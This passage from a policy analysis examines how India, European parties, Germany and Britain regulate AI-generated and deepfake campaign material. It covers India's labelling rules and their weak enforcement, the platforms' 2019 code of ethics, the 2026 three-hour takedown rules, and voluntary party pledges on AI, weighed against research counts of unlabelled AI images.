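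The Quint presents the 19 as videos "that were not labelled". If the team was looking for breaches, all of its results would be breaches however well the parties behaved, so the count doesn't show that no party labelled anything. Measuring compliance requires the total number of AI videos the parties posted. If they posted 40, leaving 19 unlabelled would mean the rule was failing badly, whereas 19 among several thousand would be respectable. The search would also have missed AI footage good enough to pass as real, which would make the true number of breaches higher.

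Videos from January, February and the first half of March also predate the Code, and The Quint dates few of them individually. A clip of Rahul Gandhi on an aircraft, supposedly leaving to conspire against India, appeared after the announcement, but it came from an Instagram page with no declared link to a party, and the instructions do not cover such pages. The number of clear breaches of the Commission's rules by a party's official account is therefore probably well below 19. It isn't zero, because some of the unlabelled reels on official accounts advertised election manifestos, which parties usually release after the dates are known.

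The Commission could estimate what share of parties' AI material is properly labelled, because every recognised party has had to log the AI material it makes since October 2025. An official could request the logs, pick 50 items at random and count how many carried a proper label when the party posted them. A dishonest party might omit items, but an outsider could catch some omissions by comparing the log with the party's accounts. The Commission has not published such a check.

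The Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), a press note of 19 April, says that officials had "identified and acted upon" more than 11,000 posts and links since 15 March, or over 300 a day. The figure covers posts that broke the Model Code of Conduct, might disrupt law and order, or spread false narratives about the polling process. A post made without AI could fall into any of these groups. "Acted upon" covers removals and police cases, but also clarifications and rebuttals, which leave the post online.

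Sarkar and Mittal cite the 11,000 figure in a passage about India's rules for synthetic political content. The mistake is understandable, because the Commission published the figure in a note that opens with its rules on AI. The same note reports that citizens lodged 323,099 complaints through cVIGIL, the Commission's reporting app, and that officials resolved about 96 per cent within 100 minutes. These figures show that the Commission can process complaints in bulk, but they are not broken down by party or by use of AI, so they cannot show whether any party account received even a reminder about a label.

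### No known penalty for a missing label

The Commission is not known to have penalised any party for leaving off an AI label. The police cases in Delhi alleged defamation and forgery. In Assam, the BJP disciplined its own employee. In the spring of 2026, The Quint wrote that it remained to be seen whether the Commission would act.

One reason is that the Commission checks paid advertising in advance but doesn't see these posts before they appear. In October 2025 it told parties in Bihar to submit all online political advertisements to a monitoring committee before publishing them, according to the Election Commission of India's *Political Parties to get advertisements pre-certified by MCMC* (2025). Tamil Nadu's election office applied the same system in 2026 and required recognised parties to submit advertisements at least three days before broadcast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions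 For AI Generated Content For Polls* (2026). An official who has to approve an advertisement can refuse one with no label. But the Commission does not treat political content on a party's own accounts as an advertisement, according to its August 2024 training slides, *Social Media & Fakes News* (2024), so the reels that The Quint found on official accounts did not need approval.

Advance approval of every party post would be a bad idea. It would delay ordinary campaigning and put officials in charge of political speech, and a committee with 48 hours to decide would never keep up. The remaining option is to penalise parties afterwards, which the Commission is better placed to do here than it was with Modi's speeches. A missing label is more like the late spending statement for which the Commission suspended the National People's Party in 2015, and the party's own records should confirm that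 AI made the post.

Suspending a large party's recognition over a reel about a burial site would be absurd, but the Commission censures people for much less clear-cut conduct. It could easily publish a list of unlabelled posts with the party's name beside each. It may have preferred to make requests privately, and if so, its figures do not include them. Confusion about the rules may also have played a part. Deccan Chronicle's account of the Tamil Nadu rules changed the ban on misrepresenting someone without consent into a duty to disclose the misrepresentation. A campaign worker who relied on that report could reasonably conclude that a deepfake of a rival was allowed if it carried a label.

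### How a real recording becomes a fake

The Commission did not have to decide whether the recordings were real when it judged the speeches of 2019 and 2024. Cheap, convincing AI makes it more believable when a guilty person calls a real recording fake, a benefit that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend".

Dismissing a genuine recording as fake works best when part of it has been altered. Suppose a politician really did offer to sell votes, and someone who obtained the recording used AI to add a sentence naming a larger sum. An examiner finds the splice and truthfully reports that the clip contains AI manipulation. The politician can then cite the examiner to dismiss the whole recording, including the real offer, while opponents can use the authentic footage to vouch for the forged sentence. Kabir's video presents the same problem. The published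 account does not establish whether the words about money belong to the altered portions, so both sides can believe what suits them.

People can also dismiss a wholly genuine recording as fake, because it is hard to prove that nobody has altered a file. Detection software only estimates how likely it is that AI made a clip, so a person can keep denying a recording that the software rates "probably real". The original file, with its metadata intact, might settle the question, but the source who has it may be afraid to come forward. Voters will make up their minds before these checks are finished. The Quint cites Georgia Tech research which found that merely suggesting that AI content is present can lower people's trust in accurate media.

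The liar's dividend is probably small for rally speeches like the one at Banswara, which thousands of people heard and television crews filmed. It is largest for leaked calls and hidden-camera footage, which are the main ways voters learn about private bargains. This made the Basu clip awkward for everyone, because a fake would have smeared the minister on the eve of a vote, while labelling a genuine film as fake would have protected a bribe-taker.

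The Commission's rules could lead parties to delete some genuine clips. A party that receives a report of manipulated content on its account has three hours to take it down. If a rival reports a genuine but embarrassing clip, the cautious response is to delete it, since three hours is rarely enough to authenticate a clip. If AI material were reliably labelled, the absence of a label would be some evidence that a clip was real. Official accounts that post unlabelled AI reels make that evidence less reliable, even when the reels are harmless advertisements for a welfare scheme.

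### Preparing for the 2027 state elections

Seven states are due to vote in 2027, five of them early in the year. Nanjappa (2026), in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur*, reported in October that intelligence officials expected hostile groups to increase their output of fake videos of politicians from five to ten a day to 100 to 150, with the aim of exhausting fact-checkers. Officials were most worried about WhatsApp messages and cloned-voice calls in rural areas, where they thought people were less able to spot fakes.

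The officials were anonymous and gave no evidence for their forecast, and at least one figure in the report looks doubtful. It states that 75 per cent of voters were exposed to synthetic media during the 2024 election. According to Sarkar and Mittal, a survey by the security company McAfee found that nearly 75 per cent of Indian internet users had encountered deepfakes. The report's figure may have come from this survey, with internet users misreported as voters. The concern about WhatsApp is better founded, since officials can ask X or YouTube to remove a post but cannot see most private forwards.

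The Commission has concentrated on its own staff. ANI's *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026) reported that on 3 July 2026 it brought more than 260 media officers to a conference on misinformation, where Commissioner Vivek Joshi warned that deepfakes erode trust in institutions. IANS's *Every action of ECI is based on the Constitution and electoral laws* (2026) reported that it held another conference five days later for about 200 officials from ten states and territories. At the first conference, Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar warned officers about "false narratives" on social media and insisted that everything the Commission does rests on the constitution and election law.

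Some of those narratives concern the Commission itself, which has faced protests over its revision of the voter rolls. It has good reason to correct falsehoods about how people vote, and its officers know that subject well. But they will also have to separate criticism of their employer from misinformation about it, which will leave them less time to check whether parties label their videos.

The October 2025 instruction will apply in 2027 without a new order, but the Commission has announced no penalty for breaking it and no plan to inspect the parties' records. Its officers will begin monitoring posts under the Code once the Commission publishes the election schedules. Until then, a party in Punjab or Uttar Pradesh that posts a video like the one of Sarma shooting at photographs could face action from the police, the courts and the platforms, but probably not from the Commission.

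## The Indian platforms' code of ethics of 2019 and the law that followed

Platforms can take down a party's post whether or not the Code applies, but the Commission cannot punish a platform by withholding an election symbol, as it can a party. In March 2019 it asked social media companies for a promise like the one India's parties had given it in the 1960s, and they produced a Voluntary Code of Ethics the next day. Since 20 February 2026 the companies have also been bound by government rules, which apply the same three-hour deadline to a far wider range of posts.

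### An industry drafts its own terms

The platforms' code grew out of Section 126 of the 1951 Act, which bans election matter during the silence period, the 48 hours before voting ends. Parliament last extended that ban in 1996, to television and cinema. In January 2018 the Commission asked a committee under Umesh Sinha, one of its senior officials, how to apply it online. SabrangIndia's *Election Commission Failed to Curb Fake News Online* draws on the committee's report, which a researcher later obtained through a right to information request. Facebook's representative pointed the committee to the industry body, the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI). The IAMAI's president then wrote to propose that a designated officer at the Commission send companies links to offending posts, with reasons, and that the companies respond promptly through a priority channel. The committee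 based its January 2019 recommendations for platforms on that letter.

The first visible step came on 19 March, nine days after the Commission announced the election. At a meeting with the companies, Sunil Arora, the chief election commissioner, cited the Model Code as an example and asked them for something similar, according to exchange4media's *IAMAI and Social Media intermediaries to frame ‘Code of Ethics’ for elections* (2019). Ashok Lavasa told them that voluntary restraint "works as effectively as any regulation". About six weeks later, Lavasa stopped attending the Commission's meetings on complaints under the Model Code.

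The companies had a reason to agree to the code quickly. In December 2018 the government had published draft rules that would have made platforms search for unlawful content themselves and help trace who first sent a message. The IAMAI opposed the draft. A working voluntary code was probably the companies' best argument that India didn't need such rules.

### What the companies promised

The most specific commitment concerned the silence period. The companies promised that valid legal orders under Section 126 would be "acknowledged and/or processed" within three hours, and that they would handle other valid requests "expeditiously". A company could keep the three-hour promise by merely confirming receipt, though people often describe it as a promise to remove posts in that time. The committee's recommendations, as SabrangIndia lists them, contain no deadline in hours, so the figure seems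 to have been added at the last stage. A shorter limit was needed because the general rules then gave platforms 36 hours to act, three-quarters of the silence period.

Other commitments were weaker than what the committee had wanted:

| Subject | Committee's recommendation | Companies' code |
|---|---|---|
| Political advertisements | Host none without the approval of the Commission's media committees | Let advertisers submit certificates, and act on uncertified advertisements that the Commission reports |
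| Openness about advertisers | Keep a repository showing sponsor, spending and reach | Use existing labels and disclosure tools |
| Reporting | Report to the Commission, possibly through public transparency reports | Update the Commission if it makes a valid request through the IAMAI |
| Oversight | An IAMAI committee to study companies' conduct | The IAMAI "coordinates" and stays in touch |

The words "valid" and "legal" further limited the platforms' code. The Model Code is not law, so companies had no clear duty to act on a post that broke only the Model Code. Within days of the Model Code taking effect, the Commission asked Facebook to remove advertisements in which a BJP legislator, Om Prakash Sharma, used a picture of an Indian pilot whom Pakistan had captured and returned. Facebook's policy director reportedly asked which legal provisions the advertisements violated. SabrangIndia treats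 this as a failure of the platforms' code, but the exchange probably came before that code, which would not have changed Facebook's response much.

### The 909 removals of 2019

On 19 May 2019, after the last phase of voting, the Commission announced that platforms had removed 909 posts at its request. PTI's *Over 900 posts taken down from social media platforms during LS polls* (2019) lists 650 from Facebook, 220 from Twitter, 31 from ShareChat, five from YouTube and three from WhatsApp. TikTok had also signed the code, but these five platforms account for all 909 removals.

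Of Facebook's 650 removals, 482 were political messages posted during the silence period. Scroll.in lists smaller groups, including 73 political advertisements in the silence period, 43 cases of voter misinformation and two breaches of the Model Code. It presents them as parts of the 909, but together with the 482 they come to roughly 650, so they probably describe Facebook alone. Either way, the code served mainly to enforce the silence period. Officials can tell from a post's date whether it breaks the silence period, just as they can measure a label.

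The count covers only what the Commission reported. The Quint reported that Ravi Shankar Prasad, by then law minister, told parliament that July that most false-news cases had come from officers attached to the state election offices' media committees, and some others from the Commission's own staff. They had reported 46 such cases to Facebook. If "false news" and "voter misinformation" mean the same thing, Facebook took down nearly all of them, which would be a good record of cooperation. But the figures omit posts that no officer noticed, how many requests companies refused, how long each removal took, and how many people saw the post first. WhatsApp's total of three is weak evidence of how common false messages were there, since officers cannot see private chats. Sunil Prabhakar, a digital expert, complained to the German broadcaster DW in 2019 that by the time a platform removes a doctored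 video, people have already shared it.

### After 2019

The IAMAI agreed to keep the code for all later elections, starting with Haryana and Maharashtra that autumn, according to the Election Commission of India's *Voluntary Code of Ethics by Social Media Platforms* (2019). The same note says that platforms "will ensure" that all political advertisements are pre-certified, a stronger commitment than the companies had written.

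*Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024), training material for election staff from the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, still listed the code among the Election Commission of India's instruments. But the Commission addressed its new demand on deepfakes that year to the parties, giving them three hours to remove such content. In April 2026, it said that platforms must act on misleading or unlawful AI content within three hours of learning of it, citing the Information Technology Act, the rules under that Act and the Model Code. It did not mention the platforms' code, and the officers acting on posts were ones whom state governments had notified under the Act.

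### The rules of February 2026

The government's amendments to its Information Technology Rules cover "synthetically generated information". Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, on a government portal, defines this as AI-made or altered material that appears real and shows a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take as genuine. Cropping, noise reduction and brightness correction don't count, so a rally photograph retouched in these ways is exempt, although the Commission's own labelling instruction, read literally, would cover it. An absurd clip, such as one of Trump and Putin contesting an election in Kerala, may also be exempt.

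Before a user posts, a large platform must ask whether the content is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and prominently label any synthetic content. Services that help make synthetic media must embed lasting provenance data and may not offer a way to remove it. These services must also try to block some material, including deceptive impersonations and fabricated recordings of events such as election violence. Companies must therefore label synthetic media even when a party ignores its own duty to do so. The unlabelled "70 Years of Neglect" video suggests that companies were not yet labelling reliably.

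The rules also cut the time for obeying a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three. In an example from *IT Act & Rules*, the IT ministry's (MeitY's) FAQ, a platform that receives an order about a deceptive video at 11:00 must comply by 14:00. Unlike the labelling duties, this deadline applies to any content ordered removed as unlawful, whether or not AI made it. Large platforms must then use automated tools to find and block identical copies of what they have removed.

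### One clip under both systems

Suppose Facebook receives a notice at 11:00, hours before polling, about the West Bengal clip that appeared to show Bratya Basu accepting bribes.

If only the 2019 code applied, an election officer would spot the clip and pass it to the Commission's designated officer, who would send Facebook the link and cite Section 126, which applies whether or not a clip is real. Facebook would have until 14:00 to acknowledge or process the request, and could ask for a better legal reason. The Commission would have to find and report each further copy.

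Under the 2026 rules, an authorised official sends Facebook a reasoned order. If the official is a police officer, they must rank at least deputy inspector general. Facebook must then block the clip by 14:00 and search for copies. Basu could also complain directly to Facebook that the clip impersonated him, and it would have two hours to act.

| | 2019 code | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The Commission | A court, or an authorised central or state official |
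| Who decides | The company, in practice | The court or official |
| Deadline | Three hours to acknowledge or process a silence-period order | Three hours to remove, at any time of year |
| Copies | Reported one by one | Blocked automatically if identical |
| Cost of refusing | Embarrassment, and perhaps a formal order | Possible loss of safe harbour |

Safe harbour protects a platform from legal liability for what its users post. A platform that lost this protection over the Basu clip could face the same legal claims as whoever uploaded it, so few would take that risk for a stranger's post.

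The Basu case also shows a danger in letting state officials order removals, since officials who answered to Basu's fellow ministers could have ordered this one. The Commission's control over officials offers some protection, but only during elections.

### Three hours and the power over criticism

The ministry defends the rules by arguing that AI now makes convincing impersonations, fabricated events and intimate images that do harm quickly. The argument is reasonable, and Prabhakar made the same point in 2019. If a platform takes 36 hours to remove a fake posted on the eve of a poll, the removal comes too late to do much good.

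However, a company has only three hours to test an official's claim, as short a time as a party has to check a reported clip. A reviewer might have to read the post in Assamese or Bengali and consider whether it is satire. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) argues that short deadlines, rising numbers of requests and the threat to safe harbour will lead companies to censor legitimate posts. The rules add to the incentive to remove posts, because they state that a company does not lose its immunity by removing content in line with them, even with automated tools, while it might lose it by leaving up something unlawful.

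The exception seems to be content that powerful people want kept. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose safe harbour unless Mark Zuckerberg apologised for the brief removal of one of Modi's own videos, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026).

The automated sweep seems to have greatly increased the number of items Meta restricts in India. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 41,357 items there under local law in the second half of 2025 and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. Meta attributes the rise to identical copies, not to more orders. That is plausible, since one order against a popular video could cover thousands of copies, so the total is a poor measure of how much distinct content the government wanted removed.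 Between March and July 2026, official agencies sent platforms about 298,000 links through Sahyog, the government's portal for such orders, and 82 per cent came from state authorities. Nobody outside government can tell how many concerned politics. *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* (Surya, 2026) reports that a request for information about Sahyog notices went unanswered.

Congress's youth wing says the sweep is catching its ordinary posts. In a petition filed in the Delhi High Court on 25 November, its social media head, Manu Jain, listed birthday wishes, a wedding invitation and tributes to a former prime minister, all of which Meta had made unavailable in India. According to the petition, their only common feature was Rahul Gandhi's name or photograph. Jha (2026) reports in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court* that the notices disclosed no order, and that Meta blocked and restored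 one post on the same day.

The petition doesn't prove that Meta filters by Gandhi's name. Youth Congress accounts post about Gandhi constantly, so most of their blocked posts would feature him under almost any faulty system. A tool that matched a single photograph instead of a whole post could produce the same pattern. Still, a wedding invitation is hard to explain as an exact copy of something unlawful. Others have also complained, including the legal news site LiveLaw, which lost two reels about Supreme Court hearings. In a report on its own challenge, LiveLaw (2026) says the Delhi High Court asked for responses on 19 November.

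Meta opposed the Youth Congress petition on 3 December. It argued that Jain should first have gone to its grievance officer (Hindustan Times, *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts*, 2026). Its lawyer said the dispute over the law was between Jain and the government (Biswas, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*, 2026). The next hearing is on 18 January 2027. In Bombay, the comedian Kunal Kamra is challenging Sahyog and the rules on blocking. X has asked the Gujarat High Court to change an order that it join the portal (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026).

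### Did the code prepare the law?

The 2019 code and the 2026 law both set a three-hour deadline, and the code may have influenced the law. It gave companies years of practice at treating an official's notice as urgent, and the Commission extended the deadline from silence-period posts to deepfakes. But the ministry has not published any reasoning that attributes the figure to the code, and two bodies could have chosen such a round number separately. The main innovation of 2026, compulsory automated searching, was already in the draft of December 2018, before the companies had promised anything. The code therefore did not give the government the idea, though it may have delayed the law a little.

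The law has made the code largely redundant for removals, since a promise to acknowledge an order adds nothing when a company must obey it within three hours. The code's other promises are still useful because the 2026 amendments don't require platforms to teach voters about election law or to check that the Commission's media committees approved an advertisement. Under the code, companies could also ask what law a post had broken, as Facebook did.

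That room may shrink again under an amendment the government proposed in the spring of 2026, which would require platforms to follow its advisories, guidelines and codes of practice to keep their safe harbour. A platform could then lose its immunity for ignoring a document that no legislature had passed and the company had never agreed to.

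## Party pledges on AI in Switzerland, the European Union and Germany

Rival parties in Europe have made written promises to each other about AI, but unlike India's Code, those promises have no backing from an election authority.

| | Switzerland, October 2023 | European Parliament, June 2024 | Germany, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Social Democrats, Centre, Greens, Green Liberals, Protestant Party | Ten Europe-wide parties, seven national ones | SPD, CDU, CSU, Greens, FDP, The Left |
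| Stayed out | Swiss People's Party (SVP), Free Democrats (FDP) | Nearly all national parties | AfD (shut out), BSW (refused) |
| Rule on AI material | Declare it, and keep it out of negative campaigns | Label it clearly, and make no deceptive fakes of candidates or officials | Use a fixed label, and put no invented words in rivals' mouths |
| Who judges breaches | Nobody | Nobody | The parties' managements, among themselves |

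### Two Swiss rules and one deepfake

In July 2023 Switzerland's FDP, a liberal party, released a poster with an AI-made photograph of climate activists sitting in a road in front of an ambulance, a scene that never happened. The Swiss Times' *Federal elections 2023* (2023) reported that no Swiss party had campaigned with an AI-made photograph before. On 25 September, four weeks before the vote, five other parties published a short code on AI.

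The Swiss Greens (GRÜNE) posted the *KI-Kodex* (2023), which contains only two rules. Signatories declare when AI has made sound or images for their campaigns, and do not use such material in negative campaigns. The second rule is unusually strict, because even a clearly labelled AI cartoon of an opponent would break it. But the code binds only the national parties. Their head offices promised to tell cantonal sections and candidates about it, so a section could ignore it without its national party breaking any promise.

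The SVP, Switzerland's largest party, declined to sign the code. According to The Swiss Times' *Rules for Interacting with Artificial Intelligence by Political Parties* (2023), it asked what counts as a negative campaign and who would monitor one. These are fair questions, and the code answers neither. The SVP also said that people who use AI crudely tend to get caught and suffer for it, as World Radio Switzerland's *Political parties agree on AI use* reported. The FDP separately promised not to misuse AI, particularly through deepfakes. Its July poster would have needed a declaration under the code and would probably have counted as negative campaigning.

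On 16 October, six days before the election, the SVP member of parliament Andreas Glarner posted a deepfake of Sibel Arslan, a Green member of parliament born in Turkey, in which she calls for the expulsion of Turkish criminals and asks people to vote SVP. World Radio Switzerland's *Candidate forced to remove AI video* reported Glarner's defence that the clip carried a symbol showing AI had made it and was titled "If Sibel Arslan was honest". If so, he had more or less satisfied the code's first rule, but he had plainly violated its second.

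The other parties could not hold Glarner to a code his party had refused, so Arslan went to court. The Basel civil court found that he had violated her personality rights. It ordered him to delete the video and pay almost 4,000 francs in damages and legal costs, according to the OECD's *SVP MP Andreas Glarner ordered to pay after deepfake video* (2024). She also filed a criminal complaint, partly over identity misuse, which had only recently become an offence. Two parliamentary committees then lifted Glarner's immunity. Bluewin's *Glarner may be investigated for fake video* reported that their majorities thought the interest in prosecuting him outweighed free expression in an election campaign.

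The law therefore gave Arslan remedies that the code could not have given her even if the SVP had signed. But she had a claim because the video showed her, and the activists on the FDP's poster were invented, so the poster gave no depicted person a claim. For invented people and scenes, the parties' promise was the main restraint. Nobody is known to have counted AI material in the Swiss campaign or checked whether the five signatories declared theirs. A survey of the parties by the public broadcaster SRF, cited by Swissinfo, found that active use of AI was not yet widespread, so there may have been little to declare. No complaint against a signatory is known.

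Parliament has not replaced the promise with a law. On 6 May 2025 the lower house rejected a Green member's motion for rules on deepfakes after discussing compulsory labels, according to datenrecht.ch's *NR vorläufig kein Deep-Fake-Gesetz notwendig*. The government pointed to a wider draft law on AI that it planned to publish for consultation at the end of 2026.

### The European code and its reluctant signatory

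The 2024 European code had more institutional support. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, presented a 2021 Dutch code to the ten Europe-wide parties and European Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová in February 2024. It then led the drafting of the European code, according to its *Driving ethical campaign standards for 2024 European elections*.

International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) contains 14 commitments. Apart from the labelling rule, it commits parties to avoid making deceptive fakes of candidates or officials, whatever tools they use, and to promptly remove any content posted on their behalf that breaks the code. Parties should keep personal and confidential information out of AI prompts and publicly disclose, preferably on their websites, any use of AI to spread their advertising. They also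 promised to cooperate with journalists and researchers who check on them, and to review the code after the election.

Early reports differed on whether Identity and Democracy, the far-right grouping, would sign. Euronews (2024) reported on 9 April, the day of the ceremony, that it had not signed but wanted to join. ANSA (2024) reported a day later that the grouping had announced it would not join. International IDEA lists it among the ten signatories, as did Euronews by July, so it probably joined late.

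The bigger gap was among national parties. Europe-wide parties are federations whose national members choose the candidates and do most of the campaigning, but International IDEA lists only seven national signatories: three in Finland, one each in Denmark, Sweden, Ireland and Germany, and none in France or Italy.

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister and the leader of Lega, posted a series of AI images between 22 May and 4 June 2024. DFRLab reported that one, of a pregnant man, had about 612,000 views. Alliance4Europe, a group that monitored the election, flagged the images as a possible breach of the code. But Lega had not signed the code itself. It belonged to Identity and Democracy, which the code required only to encourage its members to comply, so on a strict reading Salvini had not breached it.

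The evidence against Identity and Democracy itself is stronger. DFRLab found a label on only one of dozens of AI images that the grouping had used, and concluded that nearly all the posts violated the code. But the grouping had been posting such images since at least autumn 2023. A video with nine of them, which reached about 29,000 people on Facebook and Instagram, first appeared in October 2023, six months before the code existed. The migrant posters on its French website are better evidence, because DFRLab describes the grouping as publishing them even though it had signed the code. In June 2024, DFRLab wondered whether anyone would face consequences. No penalty, formal complaint or published finding from the promised review is known.

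In *Artificial Elections*, written for the non-profit AI Forensics, Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2024) counted AI images on the official accounts of 38 parties and coalitions in France. They covered 1 May to 28 June 2024, which included the European election and most of the campaign for the French parliament. Three investigators judged each suspicious image and counted it only if their checking tools agreed. They found 51 posts with AI images, all unlabelled. Reconquête, a far-right party, had 33 of them, Les Patriotes nine, the Rassemblement National seven, and two smaller parties one each. Because Reconquête posted the same material on three platforms, the 51 posts contained only 25 different images. The strict method probably missed some AI images, and the researchers excluded those they thought were only partly AI-made.

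The researchers interpreted these posts as disregard for the European code. But none of the five parties had signed it, and the Rassemblement National was connected to it only through Identity and Democracy. The researchers found no AI images from the other 33 parties and coalitions. These had not signed the code either, so their own signatures cannot explain their restraint, though some belonged to European federations that had signed. Renaissance, President Emmanuel Macron's party, had no detected images in 2024, but AI Forensics named it and Reconquête among the most prominent users of generative AI in the 2026 municipal campaign.

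### Germany's agreement and the party it shut out

Six parties in the German Bundestag reached a fairness agreement on 22 December 2024, two months before an early election. Most of it concerns older problems such as torn-down posters, personal insults and fake accounts. SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024), the text published by the Social Democrats, also has two clauses on generative AI. Signatories must label any AI-generated image, video or sound "KI-generierter Inhalt" (AI-generated content), and the label must be unmissable and inseparable from the material. They also promise not to use deepfakes to attribute to rivals statements they never made.

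The German labelling clause is stricter than the Swiss or European one. A note in the caption would not satisfy it, because the caption is lost when somebody saves the picture and sends it on. The deepfake clause covers only invented words, so a silent AI picture of a rival taking a bribe would just need a label.

If a party thinks another has broken the agreement, it raises the matter through the parties' managements, who are supposed to resolve it. Parties may well prefer this to a public dispute in the last weeks of a campaign, and a private call can get a post taken down quickly. No complaint about AI under the agreement is known, but the procedure is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a party has ever made one.

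The signatories excluded the AfD, a far-right party, and ruled out any cooperation with it in the agreement. BSW, a left-wing populist party led by Sahra Wagenknecht, refused to sign, according to The Swiss Times' *Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections* (2024).

The signatories could have known about the AI use their pledge did not cover. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, collected 883 AI-made posts from 92 far-right accounts affiliated with the AfD for *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025). The posts dated from April 2023 to November 2024, and about 4 per cent carried a label. ISD reported posts to the platforms, which had labelled none of them a month later.

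### What happened when researchers counted

Kruschinski and Votta (2026), in *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, provide the best figures available for any of the three campaigns. They gathered 68,994 Facebook and Instagram posts by 37 German parties from the last four weeks before the election, drawn from more than 5,000 accounts, including those of local branches and candidates. A commercial detector, Sightengine, estimated the probability that each image was AI-made, and trained coders checked every image that scored 0.1 or higher. They confirmed AI-made images in 945 posts, or 1.4 per cent of the total.

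The AfD used AI visuals in 7.0 per cent of its posts. The Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU combined), the Social Democrats and the Greens each did so in about 0.3 per cent, The Left in less than 1 per cent, and the liberal FDP (not the Swiss party of the same name) in about 1 per cent. The 29 smallest parties together used them in 9.2 per cent of their posts, mainly because a few relied heavily on AI. The Party of Progress, for example, used it in more than half of its posts.

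In the study, 36.7 per cent of AI posts from the other large parties, taken as a group, had a label, compared with 4.0 per cent of the AfD's. Kruschinski and Votta read this gap as a sign that voluntary commitments constrained the mainstream parties.

The figures do not quite support that reading. The group includes BSW and the Free Voters, neither of which signed the German agreement. About 98 of the group's 267 AI posts (36.7 per cent) were labelled. Most of the six signatories' AI posts breached the agreement, because more than half would have been unlabelled even if those parties had posted all 98. The count also includes notices that Facebook or Instagram added and notes in the accompanying text, which the agreement does not accept as substitutes for a label on the image.

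They still labelled far more often than the AfD, and the agreement might explain some of that. But large established parties have reputations to protect and journalists watching them, so they might have labelled just as often without it. Data on their labelling before December 2024 would help separate the two explanations, but nobody collected any. The rate of AI use isn't good evidence for the agreement either, because BSW refused to sign and used AI in one of its 692 posts, a lower rate than any signatory's.

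In *A new face of political advertising?*, Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025) examined 1,868 Instagram images from the national accounts of the main parties and their youth organisations over six weeks. They judged 68 to be AI-made, and none of these had a notice in the image or the caption. The AfD had posted 39, the Social Democrats' youth wing 13, and the CSU, the Bavarian sister party of the CDU, eight. The CSU had signed the agreement, so its eight images look like straightforward breaches. The agreement does not mention youth organisations, so it is unclear whether the Social Democrats are responsible for their youth wing's images.

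The two results can both be right, because Kruschinski and Votta counted platform notices, looked at Facebook as well, and included thousands of local accounts that Geise and colleagues left out. The local accounts also explain why the AfD's share is so different. Around half the images on its national Instagram account were AI-made, while its local branches mostly posted ordinary photographs.

The two studies' results also conflict on how well Sightengine detects AI images. Geise and colleagues ran the images their coders suspected through Sightengine too, and half scored 0.02 or less. Kruschinski and Votta would not have sent those images to their coders. Their own test suggested that Sightengine misses only about 18 per cent of AI images at the 0.1 threshold. Either Sightengine performs poorly on campaign posters with slogans laid over them, or Geise and colleagues' coders were too suspicious.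 The total of 945 is therefore a minimum, and the number of missed images is unknown.

CeMAS, a German non-profit that monitors online extremism, looked at X, which neither study covered. It found AI elements in 6.5 per cent of the AfD images it examined, and few of these images had a label. That share is close to the 7.0 per cent on Facebook and Instagram, although the posts on X may differ.

### Is signing worthwhile without the heaviest user?

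The German signatories gave up little by signing. They agreed not to use invented quotations and to label their AI images, but they could still use as many AI images as they liked. Kruschinski and Votta found that AI posts drew about 34 per cent more likes, comments and shares than other posts. If a label cancelled that advantage, a party that labelled its images would lose some attention to the AfD. But the study could not show that AI caused the extra engagement, and it did not compare labelled with unlabelled posts. In any case, the loss would be tiny for a party that uses AI in three posts out of a thousand.

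This also limited what the agreement could achieve, because the parties that promised to use AI properly hardly used it, while the AfD accounted for more than half of all the AI posts the study found. About 81 per cent of the AfD's AI posts looked realistic, and about 69 per cent had a negative tone, compared with 39 per cent for the other large parties. On 6 February 2025, the AfD's national account posted a composite of Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrats' candidate for chancellor, facing a second Merz, under a claim that his party was financing terror against itself.

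Inviting the AfD to sign might not have changed much. The European code included a far-right grouping, with little visible effect. The German signatories also had reasons unrelated to AI for refusing to deal with the AfD, and the AfD had little apparent reason to sign. India's parties accepted limits on governments partly because each might one day need the protection. The AfD posts far more AI material than its large rivals and needs little protection from theirs, so a mutual limit would mostly restrict the AfD.

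Signing can still be useful because it can restrain how the signatories treat each other. The Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats were competing for the chancellorship, and a fake recording of one party's candidate released by the other could have done more damage than the AfD's posters. The deepfake clause addresses that danger and does not depend on the AfD. Neither German study coded for invented quotations, however, so no one has checked whether the signatories kept this promise.

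Reliable labels would also let voters trust a signatory's unmarked pictures, whatever the AfD did. This is probably the best argument for a partial agreement, but it requires signatories to label nearly all their AI material, and they fell far short of that. It also requires someone outside the parties to monitor the labels. Votta's team launched the CampAIgn Tracker (AlgoSoc, 2025), a public tool that searches parties' posts and advertisements for AI material and checks for labels, but the parties weren't accountable to the researchers.

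### Britain in May 2026: an expectation instead of a signature

Before the May 2026 elections in England, Scotland and Wales, the UK's Electoral Commission, which regulates campaigns, set out its expectations without asking parties to agree to them, so no party could opt out. It told the fact-checking charity Full Fact that anyone using AI-generated campaign material should label it clearly and avoid misleading voters.

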